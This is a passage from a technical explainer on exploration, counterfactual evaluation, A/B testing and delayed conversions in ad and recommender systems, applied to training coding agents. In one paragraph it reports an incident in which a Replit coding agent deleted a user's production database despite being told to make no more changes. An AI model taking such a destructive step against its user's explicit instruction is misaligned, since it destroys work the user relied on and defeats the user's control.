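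Chapelle and Li compared exploration methods for Yahoo's display ads, with 66,373 ads and hourly updates. Always showing the ad with the highest estimated click rate gave a regret of 5.00%, and choosing ads at random gave 31.95%. Epsilon-greedy was barely better than not exploring (4.98% at best), because a random ad was usually a bad one. LinUCB reached 4.14%, and a version of Thompson sampling with narrower draws, which explores somewhat less, reached 3.72%. The ads and users were real, but the researchers simulated the clicks with a logistic model of the same form as the learning model. On real clicks, the uncertainty estimates would probably be less accurate and the advantage of using them smaller.

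Thompson sampling also performed better with delayed feedback. In another simulation, Chapelle and Li delivered results only once every 1,000 choices, and Thompson sampling's regret was about a quarter of UCB's. UCB repeats the same choice, even a bad one, until new results arrive, while Thompson sampling keeps varying its choices.

### Benefits that ordinary tests miss

Two Google studies examined the longer-term effects of exploration on users. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) point out that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show a neutral or even negative effect on engagement. One reason is that the two groups share a recommender. The system shows unproven videos to the exploring group and then recommends the good ones to everyone, so the control group benefits without having to watch the bad ones.

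Bi and colleagues therefore measured how exploration affects the collection of content, and used real-world experiments to connect growth in the collection with users' long-term experience. The case for exploration is thus indirect, and it depends on both links holding on the same platform. (Exploration is also a possible remedy for recommenders that keep narrowing what people see.)

In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making a recommender explore users' interests on a Google platform with billions of users. The recommender was trained by reinforcement learning and chose from 10 million items. The first method added an entropy bonus to the training objective, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more items. The second multiplied the reward by four when a user enjoyed an item on a topic they hadn't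 engaged with in the past week. The third marked such items in the user's history to help the model act on the new interest. In offline tests, the first two methods produced similarly diverse recommendations.

| | Original recommender | Entropy bonus | Reward for new interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Diversity of topics | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.860 |
| Relevant items on new topics | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.044 |

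In live tests, the entropy bonus slightly lowered users' overall enjoyment at the strength shown here, and a weaker version brought no significant gain. The reward for new interests significantly raised enjoyment over six weeks, although it had made the recommender less accurate offline. Adding the marks in the user's history to this reward brought a further significant gain in a two-week test. Rewarding new content providers instead of new topics had a neutral effect. Variety helped only when it led to something that users liked, and even then the effect depended on the kind of novelty.

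### Google's uncertainty score

A UCB method needs to know how uncertain each prediction is. For Google's search ads, the standard calculation would have required inverting a matrix with billions of rows. McMahan and colleagues found a much cheaper estimate in the learning rates that the model already kept for each weight. A weight's rate falls as its feature gathers evidence, so a high rate marks a feature the model knows little about. The uncertainty score adds up the learning rates of the features present:

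u(x) = Σ η_i x_i.

An ad's uncertainty score is the sum of the learning rates of its features. If no feature value exceeds 1, the score is the most that one more example could change the log odds of the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a 15% chance of a click for an ad whose features have learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.002. The score is 0.005, so the next result can hardly change the prediction. If the ad also has a new feature with a rate of 0.1, the score is 0.105, and a click could raise the prediction to at most about 16.4%. The score takes about as long to compute as the prediction, and a system could use it as the bonus in a UCB rule.

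To test the score against known click rates, McMahan and colleagues replaced the real clicks with ones generated from a trained model, then trained a new model on them. The new model's errors were larger where the uncertainty score was higher. The score tracked errors about as well as training 32 models on random samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions differed. The team did not test whether using the score to explore earned more clicks.

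The score would probably work badly for a language model. Every request, whether about web pages or Fortran, adds evidence about all of the model's dense weights, so their learning rates would be of little use for identifying unfamiliar requests.

### Who pays for exploration

When a search engine tries an ad it is unsure about, the searcher may see something less useful, the advertiser with the better ad loses clicks, and the search engine loses revenue. The advertiser being tried gets free exposure because it pays only for clicks. On a recommendation site, most of the immediate harm falls on the user. In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Kim (2021) says that exploratory items often don't match the user's interests and that recommenders have mixed them into the list disguised as ordinary recommendations. Users therefore can't tell whether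 a poor match is a deliberate trial or a mistake.

Companies can limit what they lose by exploring with a small share of their traffic. Yahoo could learn from a small "learning bucket" of visits and, on all other visits, show the article that seemed best. The recommender that Chen and colleagues studied fills some places with its most probable items and draws only the rest at random.

Yahoo was also protected by its human editors, who had picked every article in the pool, so even a random choice was a respectable news story. An agent's possible commands, however, include some that a human reviewer would reject.

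### Too many trajectories to count

Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, still resembles an ad system in that it gets no evidence about whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion it didn't show. If it wrongly stops making suggestions in some kind of file, it may never correct the mistake. Exploring does little harm here. Under Cursor's simplified reward, showing a suggestion that has a 20% chance of acceptance lowers the reward by 0.05 on average compared with showing nothing, and the programmer can keep typing.

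An agent that works through a whole task has far more options than a recommender system. With 10 sensible choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible trajectories, so the agent will almost never repeat one, and keeping a click count for each would be useless. LinUCB avoids a similar problem by sharing evidence between similar users, and a language model also generalizes from one project to another. Unlike LinUCB, though, an ordinary language model doesn't add a bonus for steps whose value is uncertain.

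Agents usually explore by sampling. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can lead to different steps. In Thompson sampling, the probability of picking an option reflects how likely it is to be the best given the evidence, so a new ad is often picked because it could still be the best. A language model, however, may give a useful step a low probability because the step was rare in its training data. A model that runs a certain debugging tool in one task out of 1,000 gets very little evidence about the tool, and rewards for its usual approach can make the tool rarer still, leaving it in the same position as the new ad that nobody clicked.

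An entropy bonus would keep an agent trying a wider range of steps, but the live results of Chen and colleagues give little reason to expect that variety alone would improve its work. Giving extra reward for an unusual step that led to accepted work would be closer to the method that succeeded. Even this is harder for an agent than for a recommender, because someone has to decide which of the agent's steps led to the work being accepted.

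Agents have an advantage over ad systems because they can read a tool's manual or run a test before committing to a change, while an ad system can't discover an ad's click rate by studying the ad more closely. Agents also explore somewhat without any deliberate randomness, since programmers bring them different languages, tools and bugs every day, which leads them to try many approaches. Chapelle and Li suggest that always showing the highest-rated ad did fairly well for a similar reason, because different users and pages led the system to different ads.

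### One attempt at each real task

Much of the current training of language models relies on repeated attempts at the same task. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes, say, eight attempts to repair one bug. If two succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a score of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, before any rescaling. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. The comparison is fair because all eight attempts were at the same bug.

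In real use, the programmer asks once, so there is only one attempt to score. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which always gives zero for a single attempt and leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Fallah and colleagues point out that such methods need an environment in which the agent can try alternatives, and they used training methods that can work from a single attempt. One of these, PPO, replaces the group's average with a second model's prediction of the reward. A success scores only 0.1 if the prediction was 0.9, because the task looked easy, but 0.9 if the prediction was 0.1. If the second model wrongly predicts a low reward for an easy task, the agent gets a lot of credit for steps that hardly mattered.

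A search engine also gets only one attempt at each search, but it can show the same ad in thousands of similar searches and use the average result in place of repeated trials. Coding tasks vary much more, and two requests to "fix the failing test" may have only their wording in common.

### When a trial does damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database even though he had told it to make no more changes. Lemkin later recovered the data, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. The case shows how much damage a single command can do, but it isn't evidence of how often exploration goes wrong, because the agent wasn't exploring on purpose.

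Regret is a poor guide to this kind of risk because it measures average reward. Suppose one exploratory command in 10,000 destroys work worth $50,000. The average loss is $5 per command, nearly 700 times the cost of wrongly showing the yarn ad. Even if a company decides that what it learns is worth $5 per command, one customer loses the whole $50,000, while the benefit goes to the company and its other users.

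### Safer ways for an agent to explore

One answer is to let the agent explore only where it can undo the result. An agent can try an unusual rewrite on a separate branch of the code, or test a database change on a copy. Its options are then similar to Yahoo's pool of approved articles, where even the worst choice is tolerable. Replit's separation of databases works the same way. But the developer has to know in advance which steps are reversible. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. The agent also gets no practice at irreversible steps, so the developer has to teach those another way.

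The agent could also offer the user two drafts. This restores a comparison on the same task, with a group of two instead of eight. The second draft costs little at Composer 2.5's $0.44 per task. The user's time is a bigger problem, because reading two long patches may take longer than correcting one. Two drafts therefore suit short edits, or a choice between plans before the work begins. A developer could ask for such a choice in only a small share of tasks, much as recommenders can limit their exploratory traffic. The user's choice shows only which draft they preferred. Both drafts could still be wrong, and the user may choose one just because it looks better.

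In simulation, an agent can attempt a task many times and break things without harming anyone, but most simulated tasks are short. *SCLATE* (2026) describes an environment for training and testing agents over days to weeks, together with their memory and the software around the model. It argues that existing training systems leave out the breaks between sessions, the memory that lasts across them, and events that occur while the agent is working. Under these conditions, an early experiment may cause trouble much later. Such an environment could make exploration more realistic, but simulated users would still react differently from real ones. It seems sensible to explore risky steps in simulation first, then let the agent use the successful ones in real work under close supervision.

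Bandit methods may be most directly useful for choosing between whole versions of an agent. A company comparing two checkpoints has only two options to test, however many trajectories each can produce, so it can give each one thousands of tasks. Thompson sampling would gradually send more tasks to the better checkpoint. If users accept 60% of one checkpoint's work and 62% of the other's, each checkpoint needs about 4,800 tasks for the difference to reach twice its standard error. That is feasible for a popular assistant, although the company wouldn't learn which steps made the better checkpoint better.

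## Estimating what a different choice would have earned

Companies usually have more ideas for a system than they can try on users. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem at Microsoft's Bing search engine, where testing a change to the ads typically took a couple of months and engineers had to build the whole change first. Reusing an old log takes almost no time or work, and the log already contains millions of choices with their results. But it has results only for the ads that Bing showed, and those were not chosen purely at random.

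### How logs mislead

Bottou and colleagues looked at whether a popular ad at the top of a page helps or hurts the ad below it. From three hours of traffic, they took 2,000 pages where the click model's estimated click rate for the top ad was below 15%, and 2,000 where it was 15% or higher. The table shows how often people clicked on the second ad.

| | All pages | Second ad rated low | Second ad rated high |
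|---|---|---|---|
| Top ad rated below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| Top ad rated 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad seems to do better below a strong ad. Splitting the pages by the second ad's own rating reverses this result. The likely reason is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad. Their searches raise the ratings of both ads, so 500 pages in the lower row have a highly rated second ad, compared with 176 in the upper row. With so few pages, none of these differences is statistically significant. A longer log could make them significant, but it would also make the misleading overall average look more certain. There may also be other hidden causes that nobody has thought to split the pages by.

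A more accurate click model might not earn more. If it learned that strong top ads take clicks from the ads below them, it would lower its predictions for second ads on shopping searches. Some of those ads would then drop to the less visible sidebar, and Bottou and colleagues think Bing would probably lose clicks and money as a result.

### Position bias

One cause of clicks is well known. People are more likely to look at results near the top of a list, which *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) calls position bias. The usual assumption, set out in *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), is that people click a result only if they have looked at it and find it relevant. For a result at rank k,

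P(click) = P(user looks at rank k) × P(result is relevant).

If everyone looks at the first result and half look at the fifth, then 10 clicks on the fifth are as good a sign of relevance as 20 clicks on the first. A ranking model can correct for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at that rank.

Those probabilities are hard to estimate. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) first tried to learn them together with the ranking model, but the learned values didn't decrease steadily down the page. It then based the weights on the click ratio at each rank, which gave clicks on the top result a weight of 1 and clicks on the tenth a weight of 2.51. But lower results may get fewer clicks partly because they are less relevant, so click ratios can exaggerate the effect of position. This kind of error biases the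 ranking, and collecting more data doesn't fix it.

Google's search-ads model uses an ad's position on the page as an input. When training the model, Anil and colleagues also discard most examples in which the ad was so far down that the user probably never saw it, and give extra weight to those they keep.

Position can also affect the feedback on a coding agent's work. A programmer who reviews changes to twelve files probably reads the first more closely than the last, so a lack of comments on the last file is weaker evidence of approval than a lack of comments on the first.

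### Inverse propensity scoring

The same idea works for any choice a system makes, as long as its log includes propensities. A propensity is the probability with which the system chose the action it took. Write μ for the old policy that produced the log and π for a new policy that somebody wants to evaluate. In situation x, action a has an expected reward r(x, a). The value of the new policy is its average reward,

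V(π) = E[ Σ π(a|x) r(x, a) ],

where the sum runs over the available actions. Multiplying and dividing by μ(a|x) gives

V(π) = E[ Σ μ(a|x) · (π(a|x)/μ(a|x)) · r(x, a) ].

This is an average over actions that the old policy chose, which is what the log contains. The value of the new policy can therefore be estimated as

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i, with w_i = π(a_i|x_i)/μ(a_i|x_i).

In inverse propensity scoring, each recorded result of an action counts three times if the new policy would choose that action three times as often as the old one did.

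Suppose a system has two ads for yarn and receives 1,000 searches from people who want to buy and 1,000 from people who are just browsing. It mostly shows ad A to the first group and ad B to the second.

| | Propensity | Showings | Clicks | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A, buyers | 0.9 | 900 | 90 | 100 |
| Ad B, buyers | 0.1 | 100 | 12 | 120 |
| Ad A, browsers | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
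| Ad B, browsers | 0.9 | 900 | 27 | 30 |

In the raw log, A has a click rate of 9.2% and B only 3.9%, but B does better with both groups (12% against 10% for buyers, and 3% against 2% for browsers). Inverse propensity scoring correctly estimates that always showing A would produce 120 clicks from the 2,000 searches, or 6%, while always showing B would produce 150, or 7.5%.

Yahoo's replay test was a special case, because its random choices gave every recorded click the same weight.

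### What the method needs

The old policy must have had some chance of choosing every action that the new policy might choose. If a system always shows its top-rated ad, the other ads have a propensity of zero, and weighting can't make up for results missing from the log. Bottou and colleagues conclude that the system must deliberately randomize while collecting data. A system that explores by Thompson sampling already randomizes, although someone still has to calculate the probability of each choice.

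The log must also record the propensities, ideally at the moment of choice, because the model that made the choice may soon change. A language model already computes a probability for every piece of text it writes, so the developer only has to save those numbers.

Even with perfect propensities, the estimate assumes that people don't adapt to the new policy. If a search engine fills its pages with poor ads, users gradually learn to ignore them, and last month's log can't show that. (Long-running ad experiments can.)

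Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing's "reserves", the minimum scores that ads need to appear above the search results. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number. The average multiplier was 1, and 95% of multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers then used the 22 million recorded pages to estimate what would have happened at other reserve levels. To check the estimates, they lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate share of traffic and measured the results. The estimates for ads shown, clicks and revenue matched the measurements closely.

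The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue, and Bing could use this one log to answer many questions. However, the estimates became much less certain outside the range of reserves Bing had tried, and this experiment varied only one number per page.

### Clipping and doubly robust estimates

A small propensity produces a large weight, which makes the estimate noisy. In the yarn example, the 7.5% estimate for ad B depends mostly on 12 clicks that count ten times each. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, more than B's lead over A, so the log is only weak evidence that B is better.

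One fix is to limit the weights, which reduces random error but adds systematic error. With a limit of 5, the standard error for B falls to about 0.9 percentage points. But the estimate for B falls from 7.5% to 4.5%, while A's falls only from 6% to 5.5%, so A wrongly appears better.

Bottou and colleagues drop the records with very large weights and calculate how much this could change the estimate. When the old policy covers everything the new one might do, the weights average 1. If the remaining weights average 0.9, about 10% of the new policy's choices would be ones the log hardly covers. For a reward between 0 and 1, those choices can add at most 0.1 to the estimate. Engineers can use this calculation to judge whether they need more data of the same kind or more exploration. In the yarn example, dropping weights above 5 leaves an average of 0.5 for the policy that always shows B, a clear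 sign that the system needs to show B to more buyers.

Another fix adds a model that predicts rewards. The doubly robust estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(x_i, π) + w_i (r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)) ],

where r̂(x_i, a_i) is the predicted reward for the action in the log and r̂(x_i, π) is the average prediction for the new policy's choices. The model supplies a first guess, and the weights correct its errors. For example, suppose a model predicts that B gets clicks from 11% of buyers and 3% of browsers. The first guess for always showing B is 7%. The 100 buyers who saw B clicked 12 times instead of the predicted 11, and that one extra click counts ten times, which adds 0.5 points and brings the estimate to 7.5%.

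The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. It hardly reduces the noise in this example because even a good model can't predict which buyers will click. It helps more where a model can explain most of the variation in results, as with a coding agent's success on tasks that range from trivial to nearly impossible.

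Engineers can also improve estimates by using what they know about how a result comes about. On Bing, people's clicks depend on the ads they see, not on the scores behind them. Different scores often lead to the same page, so Bottou and colleagues calculated weights from the probability of the page instead of the probability of the exact scores. This gave accurate estimates over a much wider range of reserves. The same method might help with agents, because many trajectories end in the same edit and a user may judge only the edit. But it would require adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that could have led to that edit, which is impractical for long tasks.

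### YouTube's correction for a page of videos

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used propensity weights to train a new policy. The YouTube system chose from millions of videos, and its training data was hours old and came partly from other recommenders. REINFORCE, the training algorithm, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Without weights, a video gets more of these updates just because the old recommenders showed it often.

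In one simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy favours the items with low rewards. Without a correction, training gives the two middle items the highest probabilities, 13.6% each, and the best item only 4.5%. Adding propensity weights lets training find the best item.

YouTube couldn't record true propensities, because the team didn't control all of the recommenders and some of them made no random choices. Instead, Chen and colleagues trained a second output of their network to predict which video the existing recommenders would show, and used its predictions as propensities. This method treats differences between recommenders as if they were random, which is reasonable only if the network has enough information about each situation.

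In a live test, the standard correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but their viewing time did not change significantly.

The standard correction has a flaw when a page shows several videos, because it trains the policy to put nearly all its probability on the single best one. If the system draws K videos independently, a video with probability π(a|s) appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π(a|s))^K. The top-K correction trains on that probability instead, which multiplies each update by

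K(1 − π(a|s))^(K−1).

With K at 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a rare video and about 3.3 for one with a probability of 10%. For a video with a probability of 30%, the multiplier is less than 0.1, because that video is already almost certain to appear. Training then stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other good videos.

The top-K version increased viewing time by 0.85% compared with the standard correction, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the gains from successive versions can't be added together, because each version became the baseline for the next test. A later test supports the viewing-time result, since setting K back to 1 (which restores the standard correction) reduced viewing time by 0.66%.

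Capping the weights mattered nearly as much. YouTube set the cap at about 20, and raising it to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a looser cap lets the policy learn too much from a few recorded choices that happened to earn high rewards.

### Why long tasks are harder

So far each weight has covered one choice. For an agent, a user's verdict follows a whole trajectory, and the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps:

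W = (π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)) × (π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂)) × … × (π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)).

Small differences add up quickly. Suppose the old model chose between two equally good steps with a probability of 50% each, and the new one prefers the first by 55% to 45%. The weights are 1.1 and 0.9, so they average 1 and their squares average 1.01. If every step is like this, whatever happened before it, the squared weight of a trajectory averages 1.01^T. Dividing the number of trajectories by this figure gives the effective sample, the number of on-policy trajectories that would be about as informative. (This also assumes that rewards are unrelated to the size of the weights.)

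| Steps in each trajectory | Average squared weight | Effective sample from 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 9,901 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 6,080 |
| 500 | 145 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 20,959 | less than 1 |

At 500 steps, a typical trajectory has a weight of only about 0.08, and a few with very large weights dominate the estimate.

Real trajectories won't follow this table exactly. At many steps both models are nearly certain to do the same thing, and those steps add no noise. But a language model makes a choice for every word or word fragment, so a task with 50 commands can involve tens of thousands of choices. If the squared weight averages only 1.0001 per choice, the average squared weight for the whole trajectory still reaches about 148 after 50,000 choices.

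This is a strong reason to train agents on-policy, because every weight is then 1 and all 10,000 trajectories count in full. Cursor does this even with Tab, whose suggestions are short. Jackson and colleagues say it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. Tab receives over 30 million requests in two hours, so Cursor has little need to reuse old data. An agent developer with a few thousand tasks a day has more reason to reuse it.

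### Using older trajectories anyway

YouTube avoided the long product by keeping only the weight of the current choice and ignoring differences in what came later. This makes training less noisy but slightly biased, and the bias grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. The bias is probably a bigger problem for agents than for video recommendations, because rewriting the wrong file early on can change every later step an agent takes.

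*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that keeps the product of the weights over several steps. It trains entirely on recorded sessions and, like YouTube's, estimates the old policy's probabilities. Keeping the product accounts for later choices, but the weights become noisier as the number of steps grows. Errors in the estimated probabilities also multiply. If each weight is 1% too high, the product is 64% too high after 50 steps and about 145 times its correct value after 500.

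Language-model training usually relies on cruder limits. PPO, for example, compares the new and old probabilities separately for each piece of text. Once a probability has moved too far in the direction the reward favours, that piece stops contributing to the update. This makes it safe to run several updates on one batch of trajectories, but it doesn't estimate what the new model would have done on a different path. Another option replaces the product over T steps with its T-th root, the geometric mean. In the 500-step example, this changes a typical trajectory's weight from 0.08 to 0.995, which removes almost all of the noise but also most of the correction.

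These methods can keep a batch of data usable somewhat longer, but even with them, a year-old log from a much weaker model isn't a reliable guide to what a new agent would achieve. Such a log is probably more useful for training a critic, which doesn't need to imitate the model that produced the work.

### Testing on live users

The most direct way to find out what a new version would earn is to give it to some users in an A/B test. No propensity weights are needed, because each version produces its own results. The main question is how many users the test requires. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a common rule for the number in each group, or arm:

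n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measure and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.)

For a yes-or-no measure with rate p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). On a website where 7.19% of users click, a test needs 516,325 users per arm to detect a relative improvement of 2%, to about 7.33%. Improvements at large companies are often smaller, and at Bing they rarely exceed 0.3%. Detecting a 0.3% improvement on this website would require about 23 million users per arm.

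Small tests can produce very misleading results. One study of 919 visits to a website found that rounded buttons raised the click rate by 55%. With so few visits, a lift had to be roughly 50% or more to be statistically significant. Kohavi and colleagues later repeated the test on three websites, each with about two million users or more. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

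An agent that succeeds on half its tasks has a σ² of 0.25. To detect an improvement from 50% to 51%, a test needs

16 × 0.25/0.01² = 40,000 tasks per arm.

Running the 80,000 tasks would cost about $35,000 at Composer 2.5's $0.44 per task. Cursor has run A/B tests on its Composer agent, but a company with only 1,000 tasks a day would need 80 days to finish this test, and it might have replaced both versions by then. Larger differences take far fewer tasks to detect, with an improvement of five points needing only 1,600 per arm.

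These numbers hold only if tasks are independent, but one programmer's tasks tend to succeed or fail together because they involve the same code and habits. Suppose each programmer brings 50 tasks, and the results of any two have a correlation of 0.1. The test then needs about 5.9 times as many tasks, or 236,000 per arm. A company that ignores this will mistake a few unusually happy or unhappy programmers for a difference between checkpoints.

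### The noise in advertising returns

Advertisers ultimately care about sales, which are much harder to measure than clicks. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) studied 25 experiments with large US retailers and financial companies. In their representative retail campaign, the ads cost $0.14 per person and the retailer made $0.50 of profit on each dollar of sales. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to increase sales by $0.35 per person. Average sales were $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

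By the rule above, an experiment would need about 735,000 people per arm to distinguish this successful campaign from one with no effect. It would need nearly 29 million per arm to distinguish a return of 15% from one of −5%, because the difference in sales is less than six cents. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the published version of the study, reports a median confidence interval for the return that was more than 100 percentage points wide. Even after a large randomized experiment, an advertiser might not know whether a campaign had been very profitable or had lost most of its money.

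Without randomization, comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is even less reliable. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the company shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't see it, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect the ad needs to break even.

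Agent developers are likely to face a similar problem when they look beyond individual tasks. Whether a programmer accepts an edit is a fairly clean measure, like a click. An agent's effect on a company's profits is harder to measure because profits also depend on many things that vary far more than the agent's contribution, and few developers have enough customers to average out that variation.

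### When both arms learn from the same log

A standard A/B test assumes that one arm doesn't affect the other. That assumption fails when both models keep learning from a shared log. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a video platform testing an algorithm that shows more long videos. The shared log then contains more long videos, which changes the control group's recommendations too, so the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the new algorithm.

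*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this problem "symbiosis bias." The bias can make a good algorithm look worse than it is or a bad one look better, and it is one reason ordinary A/B tests undervalue exploration. An algorithm that never explores can look good as long as the other arm keeps exploring, but it would do worse once the company gave it to everyone.

The obvious remedy is to train each model only on data from its own arm, but then each model has less data. YouTube avoided this problem when it tested whether exploration improves training. Chen and colleagues put 90% of users in a common group and 5% in each of two test groups. Each model trained on data from the common group and its own test group, so both had equal amounts of data, but only one had data from exploration. The exploration data increased viewing time by 0.07%. The small effect is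 unsurprising, since exploration supplied only about a twentieth of that model's data.

In ad auctions, only the winning ad produces a record, so the model that picks the winners largely determines what the other model can learn. *BAFF* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the models share a log but don't train on cases where they disagree too much about the best ad or the bid. The 2023 study instead weights each example based on how likely it was to come from each arm, an approach similar to inverse propensity scoring.

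An agent developer can avoid the problem by keeping both checkpoints fixed during a test. That works for choosing between them, but it doesn't show which way of training from users works better over several weeks. That requires two separate loops, each learning only from its own users.

Agents can also affect each other without sharing training data. If two programmers on one team use different versions of an agent, each version reads code and memory files that the other wrote. A bad edit by one version can then cause the other to fail. Assigning whole teams or codebases to one version prevents most of this but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

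## Outcomes that arrive late

Propensity weights and A/B tests both require data on how each choice turned out, and some outcomes take weeks. Many advertisers care less about clicks than about conversions, the later actions they want from people, such as a purchase. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) measured the delays in public data from the advertising company Criteo. About 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks.

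A system that trains on clicks needs a limit on how long it waits for a purchase. If it labels a click "no purchase" too soon, the person may still buy later, which would make the label a false negative. The table applies Criteo's delays to an ad for which 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase.

| Wait before labelling | Purchases missed | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% | 3.0% |
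| 1 day | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 weeks | 13% | 8.7% |

Waiting two weeks makes most labels correct, but the newest training data is then two weeks old. The model has not been trained on any data from a campaign that started last week or a sale that started yesterday.

False negatives also distort comparisons between ads. Suppose a yarn shop and a loom shop each turn 10% of clicks into purchases, but yarn buyers take an hour on average and loom buyers take a week. If the system labels clicks after one day, it will learn a rate of about 10% for yarn and, if the delays follow the exponential pattern described below, 1.3% for looms. In an auction, the system would then value clicks on the loom ad at roughly an eighth of their worth. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor wouldn't fix the comparison, because the error differs between products.

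### Chapelle's delay model

In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Olivier Chapelle (2014) introduced a method for training on fresh clicks without assuming that those with no purchase yet will never lead to one. For each click, the method predicts the probability p that it will ever lead to a purchase (a conversion) and how long the conversion would take. It assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1/λ.

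Suppose a time e has passed since the click and nothing has happened. Either the person will never convert, which has probability 1 − p, or the person will convert but needs longer than e, which has probability p·exp(−λe). Adding the two gives

P(no conversion seen by time e) = 1 − p + p·exp(−λe).

A conversion that arrives after a delay d has a likelihood of p·λ·exp(−λd). Training adjusts two sets of weights to maximize the likelihood of the whole log, including cases with no recorded conversion. The first set produces p through a logistic regression, and the second produces λ, which can therefore differ between ads and users. After training, the system discards the delay model and uses only p.

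If an ad has p = 10% and an average delay of two days, λ is 0.5 per day. After one day, a fraction exp(−0.5) = 0.607 of the eventual purchases are still to come, so 3.9% of clicks have led to a purchase and 6.1% still will. Among the 96.1% of clicks with no purchase so far, the chance of a later purchase is 6.1/96.1, or 6.3%.

| Time since the click | Clicks converted so far | Chance that an unconverted click still converts |
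|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 1 day | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 3 days | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| 7 days | 9.7% | 0.3% |

These chances determine how much the model learns from a click that hasn't yet led to a purchase. For a definite non-purchase, the prediction error that drives the update is 10 points. A day-old click with no purchase counts as 6.3% of a purchase, so the error is only 3.7 points. An hour after the click, the error is 0.2 points and the model barely changes. After a week, the click counts almost fully as a non-purchase.

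### Results on Criteo's data

Yasui and colleagues repeated Chapelle's test procedure on seven overlapping three-week periods of Criteo's data. They scored each model on the next day's clicks, allowing 30 days for conversions to arrive. Chapelle's model reduced log loss by 2.1% compared with a logistic regression that counted every click that had not yet converted as a non-conversion.

Other researchers got mixed results on the same company's data. A team at Twitter, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, found almost no difference. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, found a gain over all campaigns but a large loss on recent ones. (The setups differ, so the log losses below are comparable only within a row.)

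| Test | Ignoring the delay | Chapelle's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yasui and colleagues | 0.4076 | 0.3989 |
| Ktena and colleagues | 0.3963 | 0.3970 |
| Yoshikawa and Imai, all campaigns | 0.3571 | 0.3450 |
| Yoshikawa and Imai, recent campaigns | 0.2818 | 0.3689 |

One possible reason for the poor result on recent campaigns is that a short record can't distinguish a low conversion rate from a long delay. The ad above gets purchases from 3.9% of clicks on the first day. An ad with a conversion rate of 20% and an average delay of 4.6 days would get the same share. The test was also somewhat unfair to Chapelle's model. Yoshikawa and Imai counted purchases made after the test period as non-purchases, so a model that correctly predicted them lost points.

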